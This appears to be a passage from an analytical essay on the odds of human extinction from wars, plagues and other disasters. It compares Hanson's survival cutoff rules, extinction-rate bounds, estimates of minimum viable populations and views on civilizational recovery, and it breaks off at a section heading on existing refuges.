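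The factor was exactly 1 in 44% of cases, probably because the data set often spreads a war's total evenly over several years. Otherwise, rises and falls of the same proportion were about equally common. In each further year of war, there was about a 10% chance that the fighting would roughly double and a 1% chance that it would grow tenfold or more. These changes compound, so a war that kills 1,000 people in its first year and then grows tenfold three years running ends with 1.1 million dead. The chance of three such years in a row is only one in a million, but a war can reach the same total by many less extreme paths.

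Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less deadly the next year. The researchers suggested several reasons, including the limited population of a single country, the weakness of rebel groups compared with states, war fatigue and pressure from abroad. They simulated civil wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and a series of escalation factors from the historical record. The simulated death tolls closely matched the real ones, but when the researchers left out escalation, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

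Wars between states showed no such tendency to de-escalate, however large they became, though the data contained only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars. For the simulations, the researchers used the escalation factors of civil wars and assumed that an interstate war of any size is as likely to grow as to shrink, because states can tax, conscript and bring in allies. They also multiplied the first-year deaths by 20 and let the intensity change twice a year. The simulated sizes closely matched those of the 95 interstate wars since 1823. This shows that escalation could have produced the observed curve, but not that the risk of growth stays constant as wars get larger, because the researchers built that assumption into the model and other versions of the model also fitted.

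In the simulation, a war can kill more people than exist. The proposed reasons why civil wars calm down would presumably also apply to a world war once it ran short of soldiers or of governments able to equip them. Social collapse multiplies deaths in Hanson's account, but it might also end the fighting. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that shortages would end a war, because they could kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone ran short of anything, and no war between 1946 and 2008 included a nuclear exchange. Escalation therefore supports the curve well up to about the size of the Second World War, but gives much weaker support for extending it by a further factor of nearly 500.

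### What human survival rules out

Any predicted extinction rate has to be consistent with humanity's survival so far. On Hanson's graph, earthquake deaths have the same slope as war deaths and a third of the frequency. He calculated that, with a hard cutoff, the war curve implies about a one in 1,000 chance of human extinction each year. The earthquake curve would then imply an extinction about once every 3,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for around 300,000 years, so about 100 such earthquakes would be expected by now, and the chance of there having been none is $e^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{43}$.

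Either the earthquake curve stops early or the hard cutoff is wrong. Physics suggests that the curve stops. Humanity's survival alone can't show which is true, because with Hanson's soft cutoff the same curve would leave too few survivors only about once in 1.5 million years, and at that rate humanity could easily have lasted its 300,000 years.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this reasoning to all natural causes at once, including unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is $\mu$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. They calculated how high $\mu$ could be before humanity's survival to date became implausible. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it is about one in ten. A longer survival record would give a tighter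 bound.

| Starting point | Years survived | Ten times less likely at | A million times less likely at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils of modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils of modern humans in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

This argument has a well-known weakness, which is that any species studying its past will find that it has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that people would see an unbroken past even if disasters destroyed most inhabited planets every 10,000 years. They avoided this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation, because if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that events that permanently sterilize a planet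 happen less than once in a billion years. This limit does not apply to plagues or wars, which would leave the planet habitable.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias could distort their bound. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years and a species usually needed a million years to develop science, the few species that succeeded would be those that developed it unusually fast, and they would look back on about 1,000 years of history. Humanity's 200,000-year record is therefore still evidence against such frequent extinction. In the simplest version of their model, the bias loosened the bound by less than a factor of two. It became severe only if science could hardly ever arrive early. They found that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

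Of Hanson's disasters, the bound is most relevant to natural epidemics. If the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted could be extended from epidemics that kill half of humanity within a year to those that kill everyone, it would predict an extinction about once in 16,000 years. That rate is barely compatible with the most cautious bound in the table and much too high for the others. The comparison is imperfect because early humans lived in small, scattered groups, and disease could not easily spread between them. A germ that could never have reached everyone 100,000 years ago might now do so through air travel.

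The bound holds only for dangers that have stayed the same or diminished since early humans faced them. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Over that period, the same calculation makes survival ten times less likely only at a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 35, so it rules out almost no estimate that anyone seriously proposes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cited President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. In their example, if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound for all natural causes together. Humanity has no record of surviving future technologies, among which they named biotechnology and artificial general intelligence.

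Old dangers can also become worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the record doesn't show how the threats early humans faced might interact with the fragility of modern civilization. Hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or food imports. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accepted part of this point and calculated that, for natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year now, modern conditions would have to have made it between 14 and 870 times more dangerous than it was for most of human history.

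## Estimating how often a disaster leaves too few survivors

Estimating the chance of extinction from the curve for wars requires a rule for converting sizes on the curve into deaths when those sizes approach the population. Hanson's hard and soft cutoffs are two such rules. They give nearly the same results for every war on record but very different extinction rates.

### The hard cutoff

Let $S$ be the nominal severity of a disaster, meaning the death toll that the power law gives. Let $T$ be the population just before the disaster and $D$ the number of people who actually die. The hard cutoff is

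$$D = \min(T, S)$$

A disaster of severity 3 billion kills 3 billion people. One of severity 6.6 billion or more kills everyone, because the world's population was roughly 6.6 billion in 2007.

Hanson's draft has "max" where this formula has "min", and the chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book repeats the error. With "max", a war of severity 1,000 would kill all 6.6 billion people. The rates Hanson reported make sense only with "min", so the error did not affect them.

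Under the hard cutoff, the yearly chance of extinction is the chance that severity exceeds the population, $kT^{-\alpha}$. Hanson's rate for wars, roughly one in 1,000 per year, comes to about 9.5% per century. He gave no value for $k$, but his rate implies a $k$ of about 10.6 if the exponent is 0.41, the slope that Cederman (2001) fitted to interstate wars in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*. With these values, the formula predicts a war with at least 1,000 deaths every 1.6 years, close to the 1.91 years in Clauset's record. It predicts a war the size of the Second World War every 86 years, whereas Clauset estimated 161. Hanson's rate is therefore on the high side, even if the same curve holds for wars large enough to kill everyone.

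Under this rule, a war would leave between 1 and 99 people alive only if its severity fell less than 100 short of 6.6 billion, which has a yearly chance of about one in 160 billion.

### The soft cutoff

The other rule is

$$\frac{1}{D} = \frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{T}$$

For a small disaster, $1/T$ is negligible beside $1/S$, so deaths equal severity, as before. For an enormous one, $1/S$ is negligible and deaths approach the whole population without ever quite reaching it. Solving for $D$ gives $ST/(S+T)$, and subtracting that from $T$ gives the number of survivors:

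$$L = T - \frac{ST}{S+T} = \frac{T^2}{S+T}$$

The rule is easiest to read as the ratio of deaths to survivors, $D/L = S/T$. When severity equals the population, half of humanity dies, and when it is 99 times the population, 99 people die for each survivor. The rule therefore implies that one person in a hundred can withstand a disaster 99 times as severe as the one that kills half of humanity, and about one in a million can withstand a disaster a million times as severe.

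Fewer than $s$ people survive when $T^2/(S+T) < s$, which means that $S$ must exceed $T^2/s - T$. When $s$ is tiny compared with the population, the last term hardly matters. Putting $T^2/s$ into the power law gives

$$P(L < s) \approx k\left(\frac{T^2}{s}\right)^{-\alpha} = k\,T^{-2\alpha}\,s^{\alpha} = k' s^{\alpha}$$

where $k'$ stands for $k\,T^{-2\alpha}$. So the number of survivors also follows a power law, with the same exponent but the opposite sign. With an exponent of 0.41, leaving a tenth as many survivors is 2.6 times less likely. The result is also equal to the hard-cutoff extinction rate multiplied by $(s/T)^{\alpha}$, which makes it easy to check.

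Hanson reported, from his graph, an annual chance of less than one in 3 million that nobody would survive, and one in 500,000 that fewer than 100 people would. With an exponent of 0.41, a population of 6.6 billion and a hard-cutoff rate of exactly one in 1,000, the formula gives one in 10.6 million for no survivors and one in 1.6 million for fewer than 100. The second figure is about a third of his.

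His two figures are consistent with each other, since they differ by a factor of at least six and the formula gives a ratio of 6.6. They fit less well with his hard-cutoff rate, which would have to be about one in 310 to produce them. He may have read all three figures off a graph whose axes span many powers of ten, where a factor of three is a small distance. Extinction is 500 times more likely under the hard cutoff with his rounded figures, and 1,600 times more likely with the recalculated ones.

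The same formula gives the chances of smaller disasters. In the soft version, the yearly chance of a war that kills at least half of humanity is one in 1,000. The chance is about one in 6,600 for a war that kills at least 99%, and about one in 44,000 for a war that kills at least 99.99%, leaving at most 660,000 people.

All these rates depend heavily on the exponent because the calculation uses the curve twice, first to extrapolate from recorded wars to a war with as many battle deaths as there are people alive, and then from there to one that leaves 100 survivors. Clauset's exponent of 0.53 gave about one war of the first size every 4,300 years. Applying the soft cutoff to that estimate, with today's population of 8.2 billion, gives one war every 67 million years that leaves fewer than 100 survivors.

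The extrapolation is also extremely long, since fewer than 100 people survive only if nominal severity reaches about $4.4 \times 10^{17}$, or 26 billion times the battle deaths of the Second World War. At that scale, severity is an index of how destructive the event is rather than a count of deaths, and nobody has evidence that the power law for wars describes such an index.

### Changing the survival threshold

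Hanson called his threshold of 100 people somewhat arbitrary, and the formula shows how much the estimate depends on it. The table uses his exponent, a population of 6.6 billion and the hard-cutoff rate of one in 1,000.

| Survivors needed | Severity at which too few survive | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 million times the population | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 6.6 million times the population | 1 in 630,000 |
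| 10,000 | 660,000 times the population | 1 in 240,000 |

The last row is most relevant if the survivors are scattered, but raising the threshold a hundredfold makes extinction only 6.6 times more likely.

He claimed that halving the threshold would reduce the rate by about 25%, which is right, since $2^{-0.41}$ is 0.75. He also claimed that lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 10, perhaps with a store of frozen sperm to supply genetic diversity, would reduce the rate fiftyfold. The formula gives a reduction of only 6.6-fold, and a fiftyfold reduction would require an exponent of about 0.85.

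The error may come from another of his comparisons, in which he treated a lower threshold as equivalent to a proportionally larger world population. The two are equivalent only if severities grow in proportion to the population, which might be roughly true of plagues, since they have more people to infect in a larger world. The population enters the formula squared, so if the distribution of severities stays the same, doubling the population cuts the rate by 43%, and multiplying it by 100 cuts the rate 44-fold, close to his figure of fifty.

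Hanson's graph also separates direct deaths from deaths in the social collapse that follows. At the extreme end, only one in fifty of the disaster's immediate survivors survives the collapse, so 100 final survivors correspond to 5,000 immediate ones. He noted that doubling the share who survive the collapse would be as useful as halving the threshold. By the same reasoning, preventing every death in the collapse would reduce the extinction rate about fivefold, to one in 8 million. That estimate depends on the one-in-fifty ratio, which he made up for illustration.

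A fiftyfold increase in survivors reduces the risk only fivefold because the exponent is so low. The largest disasters are not much rarer than slightly smaller ones, so a measure that lets humanity withstand somewhat worse disasters still leaves many that are even worse.

### When a refuge changes the outcome

Suppose a refuge with 50 occupants always survives, and its occupants can find and join the people left alive outside. With a threshold of 100 survivors, the refuge saves humanity whenever between 50 and 99 people survive outside. The yearly chance of this is one in 320 billion under the hard cutoff and one in 6.5 million under the soft cutoff.

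There are many possible rules between these two. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation of war deaths implies one, although they did not intend it as a theory of survival. Running their formula backwards, and ignoring its small lower limit, makes the number of survivors

$$L = T e^{-S/T}$$

so that each additional unit of severity equal to the population leaves about 37% of the remaining people alive. The table compares this exponential cutoff with Hanson's rules for a population of 6.6 billion.

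| Severity relative to population | Survivors, hard cutoff | Survivors, exponential cutoff | Survivors, soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.9 billion | 6.0 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 10 | 0 | 300,000 | 600 million |
| 20 | 0 | 14 | 314 million |
| 1 million | 0 | 0 | 6,600 |

With the same exponent and the same one in 1,000 chance of a severity above the population, the exponential cutoff gives a yearly chance of about one in 3,300 that fewer than 100 people survive. This is much closer to the result from the hard cutoff than to that from the soft one. Raising the threshold to 10,000 survivors only increases the chance to one in 2,900.

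But the refuge with 50 occupants is more useful under this rule than under Hanson's. The yearly chance that between 50 and 99 people survive outside is about one in 210,000, some 30 times higher than under his soft cutoff. A small refuge is most likely to be decisive when people differ moderately in resistance. If they differ enormously, nearly every disaster leaves far more than 100 of them alive and the refuge is unnecessary, and if they hardly differ, no one outside survives to join its occupants. Hanson's advice to worry about extinction only where resistance varies a lot therefore needs a qualification, because more variation makes humanity safer but, past a certain point, also makes a refuge less useful.

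These figures assume that the refuge needs outside help. A self-sufficient refuge would prevent the most extinctions under the hard cutoff, up to one per 1,000 years, if it could withstand the disaster.

### Evidence for either cutoff

The historical record is almost no help in choosing among the three rules. No war in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than about 19% of the world's population, and the rules barely differ at that size. The figures above imply that a war that kills at least 19% of humanity should occur about every 510 years under the hard cutoff, 530 under the exponential one and 550 under the soft one. Detecting such a difference would take many thousands of years of accurate records. Cirillo and Taleb made a similar point about epidemics. All the death tolls in their data are so far below the world's population that a tail with a remote upper limit can't be distinguished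 from one with no limit. Hanson's earthquake curve does contradict the hard cutoff, but physical limits on earthquakes remove the contradiction.

Hanson's only empirical support for the soft cutoff was an analogy with bacteria. Burchell, Mann and Bunch (2004), in *Survival of bacteria and spores under extreme shock pressures*, subjected microbes to high-speed impacts to test whether life could travel between planets inside rocks. When the shock pressure rose from 1 to 78 gigapascals (one gigapascal is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure), the share of *Rhodococcus erythropolis* that survived fell from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. About one in 100,000 *Bacillus subtilis* survived the highest pressure. So a few cells survived shocks far stronger than those that killed nearly all the others.

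Survival of the *Rhodococcus* cells declined more gradually than a hard cutoff would allow, but more steeply than Hanson assumed. Under his rule, a disaster 78 times as severe leaves about one seventy-eighth as many survivors, whereas a 78-fold increase in pressure reduced the number of surviving cells a thousandfold. If human survivors declined that steeply with severity, the yearly chance of a disaster leaving fewer than 100 survivors would be about one in 105,000 instead of one in 1.6 million. However, pressure measures force, while severity in Hanson's formula is a nominal death toll. If deaths rise faster than force, as his exponents for earthquakes suggest, the experiment could support a cutoff as gradual as his.

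Later experiments found both patterns. *A new apparatus to induce lysis of planktonic microbial cells* reports that Price and colleagues fired yeast spores into water and found that about a tenth survived at 1.2 gigapascals and a thousandth at 24.8. They described a modest decline at low pressures and a steeper one at high pressures. *Laboratory investigation of high pressure survival in Shewanella oneidensis MR-1* used steady pressure without impact. Doubling the pressure from 0.25 to 0.5 gigapascals cut the number of living bacteria by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, yet 130 to 140 living cells per millilitre remained at 1 gigapascal, and new cultures grew from them. That looks like a hard cutoff for most of the population and a soft one for a tiny resistant minority.

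Other organisms come closer to a hard cutoff. Lily Zhao, K. T. Ramesh and colleagues put the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* between two steel plates and struck them with a third (PNAS Nexus, *Microbe survives the pressures of impact-induced ejection from Mars*). About 95% of the cells survived 1.4 gigapascals and 60% survived 2.4, but only between one in 10 and one in 10,000 survived 2.9, according to Starlust's *Microbes may survive asteroid impacts and travel between planets, new study finds*.

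Survival fell even more abruptly in tardigrades, hardy animals less than a millimetre long. Traspas and Burchell (2021), in *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts*, froze them, fired them from a gas gun into sand and watched for movement afterwards. All survived at 0.86 gigapascals, and none did at 1.14. At the higher pressures the researchers recovered only fragments. But they loaded only two or three animals per shot, so they could not have detected a survival rate of one in a thousand, which would leave millions alive in a population of billions.

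In microbiologists' simplest model of killing by heat, all cells are equally sensitive and the number of living cells falls exponentially over time. *Storage Survival and Thermal Inactivation of Listeria monocytogenes* notes that real cells often violate the assumption of equal sensitivity, so researchers frequently need other curves. Identical individuals who die partly by chance therefore produce something like the exponential cutoff. A cutoff as soft as Hanson's requires very large differences between individuals.

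People do differ in ways that cells in a dish do not. Of the differences Hanson listed, distance probably mattered most in the past, but it now protects people less. Cirillo and Taleb pointed out that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a modern one could spread everywhere. Other differences protect people only from some disasters. Good health may save someone from a germ but not from famine, and stored food helps only until somebody stronger takes it. Under Hanson's rule, a disaster has to be 66 million times as severe as one that kills half of humanity to leave fewer than 100 people. It is hard to think of any mixture of distance, wealth and health that would protect even a hundred people from a war or plague nearly that severe.

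The evidence does not settle which cutoff is right, so it is reasonable to give each some weight. The hard cutoff then accounts for most of the estimated risk. For example, giving 99% weight to the soft cutoff and 1% to the hard one puts the yearly chance of extinction by war at about one in 94,000 on the figures above, and over nine-tenths of that comes from the hard cutoff.

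## Judging whether the survivors would recover or die out

The cutoff rules convert a disaster's severity into a number of survivors. To judge whether these survivors would die out, Hanson also needed the share of them who would die in the collapse that followed and the size of the smallest group that could recover. He guessed the share and took the minimum size from studies of ancient migrations.

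### Why a collapse goes on killing

Hanson observed that hardly anything people own or know is valuable by itself. A fence is useful on a prairie but not in a jungle, and a nuclear engineer's skills may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A disaster therefore lowers the value of much that it leaves intact. It can also change relative values overnight, as when a hurricane makes fuel, timber and fresh water precious. Hanson thought the resulting windfalls provoke envy and theft.

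A smaller society also can't specialize as narrowly, because fewer people want each product. A town of a thousand people can't staff a turbine factory or keep one busy, even if every engineer survives. How quickly a society recovers depends heavily on its social capital. Hanson claimed that places with plenty of it can recover quickly from devastating wars, while places with little can stay poor despite large amounts of outside aid. He also argued that people cooperate less when the future looks short, so a severe crisis damages the social capital that recovery most requires.

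This account explains why output would fall, but it gives no death toll, and the one-in-fifty survival rate on Hanson's graph does not follow from it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes how AI might cause collapse or extinction, defines collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilization. Substantial populations could survive a collapse in this sense, so collapse should not be confused with extinction. The paper sets no numerical threshold. It requires assessors to name the functions that matter, measure their loss and specify what would count as restoring them.

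### How few people could start again

Hanson's threshold of 100 people rests on estimates that groups of about seventy settled Polynesia and the Americas. The American figure comes from Hey (2005). *On the Number of New World Founders* used data from nine stretches of DNA to estimate that the founders had an effective size of fewer than 80, about 1% of the effective size of the Asian population they came from. Effective size is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variety by chance at the same rate as the real one. It is usually smaller than the headcount, because children, old people and those who leave no descendants add little to it. An effective size of 80 could therefore mean a few hundred people.

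Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* puts the effective size between 1,000 and 5,400, partly because it makes different assumptions about how many people kept crossing from Asia. In *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) compared DNA from ten Native Americans with samples from Siberia and China. Their best estimate was about 250, with an interval reaching about 4,000.

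In *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity*, Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues (2024) simulated the Polynesian settlement of New Zealand 25,000 times. They kept the runs that best matched dated archaeological sites and the size of the Māori population in 1769. The best runs began with a single group of about 500 people. But the researchers tried only founding groups of 200 to 600, so their result can't rule out a group of seventy.

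Even an exact figure would be an imperfect guide, because founding groups that failed left no descendants to study. Successful founders also already knew how to feed themselves when they arrived, while survivors of a catastrophe might not.

Conservation biologists use a more demanding standard, the minimum viable population, which is the smallest isolated population that would very probably (usually with a chance above 90%) last for many generations. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), an overview that Hanson co-wrote, reports estimates for humans from 150 to 40,000 and notes that some researchers reject any fixed number. It suggests 100 to 500 for a favourable setting such as a purpose-built refuge. It adds that in a hostile environment, a group that small might well die out from disease, natural disasters or internal strife, even with enough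 genetic variety.

Survivors count towards any of these thresholds only if they can reach one another. Suppose that people could find each other within an area the size of Great Britain, about 210,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so if survivors were spread evenly over it, there would have to be about 70,000 of them for each such area to contain 100. Real survivors would cluster along coasts and rivers, which lowers the number, but Hanson's "many thousands" still looks about right or even low. Under his soft cutoff, extinction would be about 15 times more likely with a threshold of 70,000 than with one of 100.

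### Three catastrophes and their aftermath

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered whether each of three catastrophes would cause humanity to die out within about a generation in a 2020 post titled *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* She defined collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, failing at once for more than six months. She assumed a starting population of eight billion and expressed her probabilities in words.

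| Assumed deaths | Survivors | Example | Infrastructure and climate | Her estimate of later numbers | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | A limited pandemic | No major damage, normal climate | Tens of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Nuclear war | Major damage, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | War with nuclear and biological weapons | Extensive damage, temporary severe cooling | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

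In the pandemic case, Rodriguez doubted that civilization would collapse everywhere, but she worked out what would happen if it did. The food left in shops and stores would feed billions of people for a year at most. She expected people to fight over it until few enough were left for the remaining supplies to last, perhaps for up to a decade. The survivors could learn to farm in that time. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she thought that at least a tenth of them would still have the land and tools to continue.

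She also considered evidence against this view. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has described expeditions of fit, well-supplied Europeans who died in places where local people thrived. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replied that survivors of a modern collapse would have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and libraries. She searched a popular survival handbook for the facts the explorers had lacked and found nearly all of them, although reading how to catch a seal is much easier than doing it.

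A commenter on her post thought that a collapse made no sense if half the population died and nothing was destroyed, because each survivor would have twice as much stored food, farmland and accessible oil. Survivors could abandon the worst half of the farms and power stations. Agriculture also makes up well under a tenth of the world economy, and most of that effort goes into luxuries such as meat. The commenter added that the Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor, which is evidence against Hanson's multiplier, at least for a farming society. Another reply was that workers in critical industries would stay at home during a pandemic that deadly. Fear of infection might then limit cooperation to groups of about 100, and starving people might hunt the most useful animals to extinction.

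Rodriguez cited climate models in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius, but the Southern by only 5 to 10. She thought farming would remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and Africa, and that the cold would last ten years at most. For fallout, she started from a 1983 estimate that 10,000 megatons of bombs would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal, and scaled it down to 7.5% because present arsenals hold about 2,500 megatons. Billions of people could live on that land, but much of the world would escape lethal fallout.

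David Denkenberger, one of the experts she consulted, directs a group that studies how to feed people after such disasters. He qualified her summary of his view, saying that he did not expect extinction but considered its probability "non-negligible". He explained that people would need to grow hardy crops in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but these crops mostly grow far from there, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether anyone could still move seeds over long distances.

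Rodriguez argued that fighting among the survivors could cause extinction only if they used weapons of mass destruction. People who can barely feed themselves would struggle to use such weapons, and their targets would be widely dispersed. Commenters found this too optimistic. One pointed out that societies might regain the ability to use their old weapons before they regain treaties, police and chains of command, and that billions of deaths would leave many people wanting revenge. Another raised the security dilemma, in which two sides that would both prefer peace fight because each fears the other will strike first. The commenter who had dismissed collapse in the pandemic case thought most of the extinction risk from war came from future arsenals with millions of nuclear weapons and many kinds of germs.

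If only 800,000 people survived and they lived in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez expected hilltop fires, improvised radios, working cars, and common destinations such as rivers and cities to bring bands together within a generation. She worried more that they might avoid each other for fear of infection.

Rodriguez tested her conclusion with a simple calculation. If $n$ groups each have the same chance $p$ of dying out, and their fates are independent, then the chance that all of them die out is $p^n$. For 800 groups of 1,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, that is about one in 3,000. For 80 groups of 10,000 with the same 99% chance, it rises to 45%, but she thought 90% was the highest reasonable chance for a group that large, which lowers the result to about one in 5,000.

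The assumption that groups die out independently matters most here. If there is a 5% chance that a shared threat, such as a long winter or a germ that migrants carry, kills every group, then the probability of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. That is about 150 times the one in 3,000. Rodriguez acknowledged that any such correlation would make her figures too low. The formula also counts a single surviving group as success, whatever its size. If 80,000 bands of ten each had a 99% chance of dying out, about 800 bands would remain. Each would have roughly 190,000 square kilometres to itself, and none would be large enough to last unless some of them met.

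Rodriguez judged that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors is between 80,000 and 8,000. She counted people alive just after the catastrophe, whereas Hanson's threshold of 100 counts those left after the collapse. At his rate of one in fifty, his 100 correspond to 5,000 immediate survivors, so her threshold is 1.6 to 16 times his. Her guesses about the aftermath are compatible with that rate. She guessed that between one in 40 and one in 400 of the immediate survivors would live through the fighting in the pandemic case, if civilization did collapse, and that between about one in 10 and one in 80 would be alive some decades later in the worst case. This agreement is weak support, however, because both rates are guesses and she reported spending no more than ten hours on any one of her questions.

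### From survival to recovery

Survivors may never recover. A few hundred people on a remote island might last for many generations, as Baum and colleagues observed, and then die out in a disaster that a larger population would have withstood.

Hanson estimated that 100 survivors could return to the present population and productivity within 20,000 years. He assumed that after a period of hunting and gathering they would grow as fast as early farmers, whose population he said doubled every thousand years. Growing from 100 people to 6.6 billion takes 26 doublings, which would take 26,000 years at that pace, or less once industry returned. Population alone could recover much faster. In the simulations by Tomlinson and colleagues, the Māori population grew by about 1% a year, which doubles it in 70 years. But survivors who remained hunter-gatherers might hardly grow in number, since Hanson says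 such populations once took a quarter of a million years to double.

Baum and colleagues thought farming would very likely return, because survivors would have libraries and crops that farmers have improved over thousands of years. If survivors lost both, they might have to wait for a suitable climate, since agriculture arose in only one of the roughly three warm periods of the past 300,000 years.

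Recovering industry is much less certain, and Baum and colleagues thought a society that lost it would have about an even chance of regaining it. Industry has arisen only once, in Britain, while China, India, Greece and Rome had advanced farming and large trading networks without industrializing. *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports the views of two historians who disagree. David Christian thought that a species able to pass on large amounts of knowledge was essentially bound to learn to use fossil fuels. Joel Mokyr thought that industry needed an unusual scientific culture, without which nobody would have developed computers or antibiotics.

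Survivors would also have fewer natural resources. Hanson's draft dismissed this problem, arguing that growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. The overview he later co-wrote predicts, with little confidence, that each successive civilization would be smaller than the last, mainly because earlier ones would have burned the most accessible fossil fuels. Scrap metal in ruined cities and energy from rivers would make up for part of the loss.

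Rodriguez estimated the delay in a draft on stagnation that she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and posted more than two years later. She guessed that a farming society meets the conditions for an industrial revolution about once in 10,000 years, and that leftover tools and knowledge would speed recovery by a factor of 3 to 90. Her best-case range was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000 years. She compared these delays with a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, a bound based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, and put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

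That range is too narrow. The bound based on fossils of modern humans from Ethiopia allows an extinction rate ten times higher, and at that rate the chance of surviving 33,000 years is only 68%. Both bounds also describe a species that was spreading over several continents, and a few thousand survivors would be much more vulnerable. When she posted the draft, Rodriguez warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She also said she now considered stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

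A recovered civilization could also collapse again. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten futures over 1,000 years. In their model, a society collapses when it runs out of resources or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. In the worst of the ten, the society uses up its original resources in 240 years, lies dormant for 100, and restarts with a tenth of them, which lasts only 24 years. It is active for about 38% of the 1,000 years. If it regained 35% of its original resources after each collapse, it would be active about 58% of the time.

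Resource use and the fraction regained affected the results most. Blanco and colleagues chose values for both to fit the scenarios' stories rather than deriving them from observations. They also assumed that every society eventually restarts, so their model can't show how often a society would fail to restart.

Let $r$ be the chance that the survivors of a collapse regain an industrial civilization, and let $g$ be the new civilization's chance of a long future, as a fraction of the present one's. The collapse then destroys a share $1 - rg$ of the long-term prospects that extinction would destroy. If $r$ is 97%, Rodriguez's lowest figure, and the new civilization's prospects are as good as today's, the share is 3%. If $r$ is 50% and depleted resources halve the new civilization's prospects, the share is 75%. Two such collapses in a row would destroy 94% of what extinction would.

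How much this matters depends on how common survivable catastrophes are. Under Hanson's soft cutoff, wars that kill at least 99% of people are about 240 times as frequent as wars that leave fewer than 100 alive. Even if each of the more frequent wars reduced the expected value of the long-term future by only 3%, they would do about seven times as much expected damage in total as the rarer wars. Under the hard cutoff, wars that kill everyone are about three times as frequent as wars that kill more than half of humanity but spare some, so extinction accounts for most of the loss.

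## Sorting disasters by whether a refuge would matter

The cutoff rules consider only a disaster's severity, so a plague and a nuclear winter that kill the same share of humanity count as the same event, even though a sealed refuge can keep out germs but can't restore sunlight. Beckstead instead went through a list of proposed global catastrophes and asked whether people in a refuge would survive each one, and whether their survival would make a difference.

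### Beckstead's test

Beckstead described building a refuge as a bet on three things. A global catastrophe has to happen, the people in the refuge have to live through it, and they must then be able to help civilization recover when the people outside could not have managed alone. If any of these is false, he saw no distinctive case for the refuge. As a formula, the chance that a refuge decides humanity's future is

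$$P(C)\times P(S \mid C)\times P(N \mid C, S)$$

where $C$ is the catastrophe, $S$ is the survival of the people inside, and $N$ means that they bring about a recovery nobody else could. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this century, the refuge would withstand it half the time, and its occupants would be both needed and able to help in 2% of those cases. The refuge would then be decisive with a probability of one in 10,000.

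Beckstead gave no such numbers. He set aside how likely each catastrophe is and judged only the other two terms. When one of these is high, the other tends to be low, because a disaster violent enough to kill everyone outside is usually violent enough to breach the refuge.

His list came from works by Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the judge Richard Posner, the astronomer Martin Rees and others. He left out slow changes, such as a long decline in births, and sequences of disasters, such as an engineered plague followed by an asteroid. Such a sequence is very improbable if the disasters are independent, but they need not be. A nuclear war, for example, would destroy many of the hospitals and laboratories needed to control epidemics. A second disaster could also kill the survivors of the first, so leaving out sequences probably makes his assessment of refuges a little too negative.

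### The refuges that already exist

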